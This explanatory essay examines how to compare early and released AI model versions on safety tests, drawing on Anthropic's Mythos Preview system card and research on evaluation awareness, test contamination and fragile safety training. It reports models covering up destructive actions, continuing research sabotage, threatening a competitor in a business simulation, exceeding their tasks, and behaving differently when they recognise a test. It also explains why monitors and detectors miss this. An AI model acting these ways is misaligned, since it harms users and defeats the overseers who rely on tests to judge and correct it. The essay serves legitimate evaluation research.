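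Comparing versions is even harder when the behaviour is very rare. In monitoring Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions, and none by the final version. By the 3 ÷ n rule, Anthropic would need about three million sessions of the final version without a cover-up to conclude that its rate was also below one in a million.

Safeguards can also change during the same period. Both early and final versions very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic then added filters and network controls to prevent this. A later drop in such leaks could be due to those controls rather than a change in the model.

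### Which Mythos tests compare early and final versions

Only some of the comparisons in the Mythos Preview system card concern what changed between the early and final versions.

| Test | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions on simulated company systems | Early and final Mythos Preview, and three earlier Claude models | Final version lowest, with 0.3% destructive |
| Destructive actions not fully disclosed to the user | Earlier and final Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 | None for the final version |
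| Continuing to sabotage research | Two pre-release checkpoints, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 12% and 7%, then 3% and 4% |
| Broad automated audit | Final Mythos Preview and earlier Claude models | Deception less than half as frequent as with Opus 4.6 |
| Continuing real sessions that went wrong | Final Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview less destructive |
| Competing in a simulated business | Earlier Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview the most aggressive |

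The test on simulated company systems comes closest to an early-versus-released comparison. The model is partway through a task, under time pressure and unable to ask for guidance, and a destructive shortcut would solve the problem. Anthropic also counts giving up without looking for a safe solution as a failure, which serves much the same purpose as measuring over-refusal. The final version took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, so the total failure rate of 0.8% is not the rate of destructive actions.

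Anthropic built this test for Mythos Preview because it was concerned about reckless actions. If incidents with the early versions shaped the scenarios, the test may be especially hard for those versions, just as prompts chosen because an early model failed them would be. But Anthropic says it doesn't train on the same prompts or detailed scenarios, so the final version is unlikely to have done well just by learning them.

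Whether the new model looks better in the test of research sabotage depends on what it is compared with. Outside testers gave each model a record of work in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine a piece of safety research, then measured how often the model actively continued the sabotage. The rate fell from 12% for the earlier checkpoint to 7% for the later one, but that was still more than twice the 3% for the new model's predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both checkpoints came from before the release, so neither result describes the exact version that partners received.

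In another test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive. It cut off each session just before the destructive action and had both models take the next step. Although every original session had included a destructive action, each model took one less than half the time, which is an example of the regression to the mean that affects saved prompts.

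Anthropic allows for this by collecting new actions from both models. It also warns that some bias remains, because a model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look better on these sessions. The gap between the two models depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Running an early version of Mythos Preview on the same sessions would show whether the later training had helped, though sessions from early versions would be biased against that version.

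The business simulation resembles Apollo's test of Opus 4. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run vending machines in competition with other Claude models, and warned it in the prompt that only the most profitable would continue operating. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic regretted being unable to provide the final version. Based on its other tests, it expected that version to behave at least modestly better.

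The Opus 4 retest is a reason to be cautious about that expectation. Andon's prompt resembles a strong goal nudge, the setting where further training had made no significant difference to Opus 4.

### Better test results and more serious incidents

According to Anthropic, every version of Mythos Preview that it used, including the early versions behind the incidents, seemed less risky than Opus 4.6 on tests of what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic attributes the incidents to Mythos Preview being more capable and to staff using it for more kinds of work, often with less supervision.

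Suppose the old model causes an incident in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the new one in 1 of every 20,000, but staff give the new model five times as many tasks. The new model then causes 2.5 times as many incidents, even though the rate has halved. Each incident may also do more damage, because a more capable model can do more with the same access. D measures only the change in the rate, so a developer has to report use and severity separately.

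The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and the most common complaint from staff was that it kept going when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic advised its partners not to use it where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Anthropic also found signs inside the model that it often suspected it was being tested, which the next section covers.

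### Models that never reach release

Both cases end with a better final version, but this is partly because developers publish system cards mainly for models they release. Suppose ten early models misbehave badly, further training fixes six of them, and the developers abandon the other four. If only the six fixed models get system cards, training will appear in the published comparisons to have worked every time, when it worked 60% of the time.

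Outside test results can be missing even for a released model. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 for the model's February 2026 release but declined to provide a formal assessment.

If poor test results lead a developer to shelve a model, there is an early version but no released one to compare it with.

Suppose the developer later trains the model further and releases it. The shelved version would be an obvious "before" model for a comparison, but because it was shelved for failing certain tests, some of the improvement could be due to chance or to training aimed at those tests. To find out, the developer would have to run both versions on tests that played no part in the decision to shelve the model or in the retraining.

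## Whether the improvement holds outside the test

Suppose the invented developer has tested the right two models on fair prompts, used the same grader throughout, and measured a D of 32 points with a narrow margin of error. The released model may still behave worse in use than it did in the test. Training may have improved its answers to this test and little else, or the model may behave well mainly when it detects that it is being tested. A little further training could also undo even a real improvement.

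### Training towards the test

Developers test early versions to find and fix faults, so test results inevitably influence training. The comparison becomes misleading when the score improves more than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Training a model against its own grader or reusing the test's prompts can cause this.

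Test prompts sometimes end up in the training data by accident. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, researchers trained some small models on safety text in the last stretch of pretraining and others on ordinary web text. They then searched the safety text for prompts from three public sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Prompts in the test | Prompts that overlapped the safety text |
|---|---|---|
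| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 |
| XSTest, harmful requests only | 200 | 3 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 |

BeaverTails overlapped so much because the researchers had drawn part of the safety text from the same collection. They removed the 196 overlapping prompts before reporting their main results. Of these, 185 were exact matches, so a search for identical text would have missed the other 11. The overlap was in pretraining data, so a developer who searched only the later training data would have found none of it.

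Removing the overlapping prompts made a modest difference overall. The models with safety text kept their refusals better during later training, by an average of 9.1 points across the three sets with every prompt included and 8.2 points without the overlapping ones. If the whole change came from BeaverTails, the advantage on that set fell by about 2.7 points, to 5.2. Overlap can therefore account for about a third of the effect on one test while changing the average only slightly.

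Many public tests include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their data and exclude it. When Anthropic uses a public dataset to test alignment, it uses these strings to keep the dataset out of training. This method misses copies of the prompts if someone has removed the string, so developers still need to search for the text of the prompts.

Training prompts can also resemble a test's prompts without being copied from it. Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a few dozen training prompts that came from the same tools as its automated audit. Anthropic made them as an exploratory effort and says this was "unusual enough to be worth noting". It points out that there were few prompts and that the auditor adapts, so a model that had learned to behave well in a few specific cases would soon meet new ones. The model could still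 have learned the auditor's general style, though a few dozen prompts would be very little training for that.

A developer can fit a model to a test even without training on test material. Suppose it trains ten versions that all have a true violation rate of 5%, tests each on 400 prompts, and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. If the scores vary independently, the released version will average about 3.3% on the test but 5% on new prompts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that frequent rounds of adjusting and retesting can cause overfitting, especially when the developer has many things it can adjust.

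### How Anthropic separates its tests from its training

In the same update, Anthropic describes a three-layer system modelled on the way machine-learning researchers divide their data. The outer layer is its alignment audits and its monitoring of training and use. Anthropic doesn't train against this layer or use it to choose between possible fixes. When the outer layer reveals a fault, staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third, separate source.

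This is a sensible design, because a fix that works only on the middle layer's test should fail in the next audit. But repeated use weakens the separation between the audits and training. Anthropic acknowledges that it acts on what the audits find, so the findings influence training indirectly. If a second audit shows that a fix has failed and staff try another, the audit's result has affected which fix they use.

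Anthropic followed this approach after the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview. It added training environments that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, taking destructive shortcuts, or going beyond its task. Some began at a point where the model had already misbehaved, to teach it to admit what had gone wrong. The new environments gave no reward for finishing the task, since such a reward might have taught the model to do the same things more covertly.

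Anthropic designed these environments to differ from its tests and did not check them against any test while developing them. It also didn't try to copy the situations where staff had seen the behaviour, so it attributes any later improvement in those situations to generalisation. It judges that there is a low risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment tests.

Memorised scenarios are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but it may still be narrow. The final version scored 0.3% on the test of destructive actions, which are the same kind of harm as the destructive workarounds and cleanups covered in the new training.

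Anthropic also discloses that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Rewarding a model for its reasoning can teach it to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, which makes tests that rely on the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error affected the final model. The same error occurred in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a comparison with either model might not reveal its effects.

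### Held-out prompts and held-out kinds of harm

A developer can test how far an improvement extends by holding two kinds of material back from training. Held-out prompts are new requests about kinds of harm that the safety training covered. A held-out kind of harm is a whole subject, such as fraud, that the developer left out of the safety data. The developer also has to avoid using either to choose between versions. The results might look like this.

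| Requests | Early model | Released model | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that appear in the safety data | 36% | 1% | 35 points |
| New requests about the same kinds of harm | 35% | 3% | 32 points |
| Requests about a kind of harm left out | 34% | 22% | 12 points |

The small gap between the first two rows suggests that the model memorised very little. The third row shows that most of the improvement doesn't extend to a new subject. If the developer had tested only new requests on familiar subjects, it would have had no warning that the released model might respond badly to a kind of misuse nobody had thought of.

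A developer is unlikely to leave weapons or self-harm out of a product's safety data just to run this test, but it can train separate branches of the model, each without safety data on one subject. The test should also include matched harmless requests on the missing subject, because a model that has learned to refuse anything unfamiliar would otherwise appear to generalise very well.

In a small example from Anthropic, one of its models had refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, which Anthropic traced to an imbalance between other safety datasets. It corrected the imbalance without adding any data on AI safety research, so any improvement on those requests has to come from generalisation. This kind of fix can take several months to develop, as one for blackmail did, and Anthropic has deliberately not tried to change its models' whistleblowing because it hasn't done the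 same analysis of the cause.

### When the model notices the test

Even a test with entirely new prompts can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. The violation rate is then a mixture of two rates:

test rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share unrecognised × rate when unrecognised

Suppose the released model recognises 80% of the test prompts. It gives harmful answers to 1% of those and to 11% of the others:

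0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

If the released model misclassifies only 1% of similar requests in ordinary use as tests, its violation rate there is about 10.9%. If the early model's rate is 35% in both settings, the true difference between the models, D, is 24 points rather than 32, and the released model gives harmful answers more than three times as often in ordinary use as in the test.

The early and released models can also differ in how often they recognise tests, which makes the comparison harder still. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked this across the training stages of two OLMo 3 models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to tell test prompts from real conversations. The base models already contained a usable signal, which became clearer after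 supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, for signs that the models recognized the prompts as a test. The table shows how often it found any sign, though most of the signs were weak or ambiguous.

| Training stage | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters |
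|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Finished reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

If a developer uses a base model as the early model, the two models may therefore differ in test recognition as well as in caution. An early instruction-tuned model would be a closer match, though the last row shows that recognition can rise later too. The probe, however, compared conversations from one source with test questions from others, so it may have picked up differences in subject or style. On individual prompts, its scores also had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test.

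### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Most developers look in a model's writing for signs that it knows it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found clear signs of this in about 5% of its audit conversations with Opus 4. It saw little change in the model's behaviour in those conversations and took this as slight reassurance. But it added that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had shown warning signs that future models might be able to subvert such tests.

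A model can become less likely to write that it is being tested even as it recognizes tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute on two Claude models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

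The second row suggests that test recognition rose, whereas a developer with only the first row would conclude that it had fallen by almost four-fifths. The second measure is also imperfect, because asking the model whether the conversation was a test may prompt a suspicion that it didn't have while it was answering.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested, using a tool that turns the model's activations into short English descriptions. It removed audit conversations that openly mentioned testing, then had another model check both the descriptions and the answers for signs of recognition. These signs appeared in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns, usually only in the activations. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign.

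In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company, the same method found seven cases, or roughly 0.3%. The audit was therefore much easier to recognise as a test than the coding work was to see as unusual. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, because the audit contains far more dramatic situations than everyday programming. Anthropic notes that real high-stakes work might also produce more false suspicions.

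Rates were especially high in some scenarios, such as those where the model faced shutdown or had great freedom in a high-stakes situation. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios differ in many ways besides how much they look like tests. A scenario that strongly encourages misbehaviour might also look more like a test, and the two effects could cancel out.

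### Changing recognition while keeping the prompt the same

Dividing answers by whether the model recognised the test has the same weakness, because the requests it recognises as tests may be the most blatant ones, which are also the easiest to refuse. Researchers can avoid this by changing whether the model recognises a test while keeping the prompt the same.

Anthropic found patterns in the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview that were associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently under observation. It weakened each pattern and ran the audit again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown hardly changed. As a control, Anthropic also altered unrelated patterns, and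 this had smaller effects or none it could distinguish from chance.

The early version still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so recognising tests probably doesn't explain all of its advantage over them. But Anthropic compared it with the older models in their normal state. If weakening the same patterns made those models behave worse too, the new model's advantage could be larger than it looks. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement between the early and final versions depends on recognition, since Anthropic ran it only on the early version.

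*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment that compared models before and after training against scheming and also varied whether their reasoning mentioned a test. The training used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Donnelly and colleagues report that adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often the models took covert actions, meaning actions they hid from the people overseeing them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore depend on the models recognising the tests.

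The design can separate the effect of training from the effect of recognition. The invented figures below show what the results could look like.

| Share of runs with covert actions | Before training | After training | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning left alone | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Mentions of a test removed | 24% | 9% | 15 points |
| Mentions of a test inserted | 15% | 1% | 14 points |

Here, training lowers the rate by 15 points even when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, so most of the improvement is real. But the trained model still takes covert actions in 9% of those runs, more than four times the 2% that an ordinary test would give. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the 9% figure as much as D.

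Removing a remark from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped suspecting a test, so even the 9% may be too low. The effect also varies between studies. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing these remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. They also cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of tests made some safer and others less safe. Developers therefore have to measure the effect in their own models and can't rely on a correction calculated for another model.

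### How reliable the detectors are

Donnelly and colleagues also tested the tools for finding unspoken recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign gave them a record, which researchers normally lack, of which prompts the model had recognised as tests.

They tried ten probes and two other methods of reading activations, none of which used information about the sign's meaning. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the sign would appear, though this should have been a fairly easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues. They didn't test Anthropic's description tool, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic found that its own probe agreed only weakly with that tool, which is another reason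 to treat the 7.6% as a rough estimate.

The sign also shows how much recognition can depend on the kind of test. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. It appeared in 14.8% of answers to real users' conversations. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The sign may miss some cases, because the original Qwen model mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its reasoning on HarmBench, compared with the sign's 5.0%.

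*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. For a comparison of early and released versions, the most relevant measurement is how often each model recognises the prompts used to calculate D as tests, and a low rate on some other test can't replace it.

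No detector is fully reliable, so the extra check should not depend on only one. The developer can take harmful requests from real use, with users' privacy protected, and run both models on them in their original context. The developer can also weaken both models' ability to recognize tests, and make unrelated changes to the models as a control. If D stays near 32 points under both conditions, test recognition probably explains little of the gain. If D falls to 10, the released model has mostly learned to behave well in tests.

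### How easily the old behaviour returns

A model that behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test can still be close to behaving badly. Further training can bring harmful answers back, as the maths training in *Safety Pretraining* did. An ordinary test can't show how close the model is, because it records only the model's current behaviour.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, demonstrated this with three small open models. They built an altered version of each that refused harmful requests at least as often as the original but was much easier to push into harmful behavior. They then compared each pair twice, first in an ordinary test and then while making small, targeted changes to the models' internal states.

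| Model | Harmful answers in the ordinary test, original and altered | Harmful answers under internal changes, original and altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0%, then 0% | 3%, then 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 2%, then 0% | 9%, then 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 13%, then 5% | 48%, then 82% |

If the original Qwen model were the early version and the altered one the released version, D would be an improvement of 8 points, even though the altered model is much easier to push into giving harmful answers. A probe that only read the models' activations also failed to distinguish the altered versions from the originals. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models weren't just fragile in general.

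Jiang and colleagues also trained the altered and original versions on harmful examples. All three altered versions reached a high rate of harmful answers within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 on average.

This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary safety training produces them. Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one whose safety training had been undone. Of the other four, only Qwen 2.5 showed a clear weakness. It gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 prompts under a targeted change and 8 of 60 under a random one. Five models are too few to show how common the problem is, and some of the main experiments used only 24 prompts.

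The danger also depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone can change the internal state of a model whose parameters are public, but users of a closed product normally can't. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompts alone can exploit the weakness, but in the one case they tested, an automated attack that used only text succeeded on 52% of requests to the altered Llama model and 16% to the original.

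The models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* show a milder version of this, though nobody designed a weakness into them. After fine-tuning, the models given ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and those given safety text refused 88.2%, so a test at that point would have shown the two groups to be about equally cautious. Both groups then had the same preference training, which used ordinary requests and didn't target safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the first group and by 24.0 in the second.

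The researchers used models with only 1 billion parameters, and the advantage nearly disappeared when they added the same amount of safety text to a model that had already undergone far more pretraining. The safety text had mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse. The models that kept more of their refusals also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two groups' answers were.

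To check whether an improvement lasts, the developer can give copies of both models the same small amount of further training on harmless data, then repeat the test.

| | Early model | Release candidate A | Release candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate at first | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Violation rate after harmless training | 37% | 6% | 29% |
| D at first | | 32 points | 32 points |
| D after harmless training | | 31 points | 8 points |

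The candidates look identical in the ordinary comparison, but only A keeps most of its improvement. This difference matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or download its parameters. For a downloadable model, the developer should also test internal changes, as Jiang and colleagues did, with random changes as a control.

The developer needs to decide how much further training to do, and what type, before seeing the results, because enough harmful training will undo the safety training of any small open model. It should also test the model on matched harmless requests after the extra training, to check that over-refusal doesn't explain the remaining improvement.
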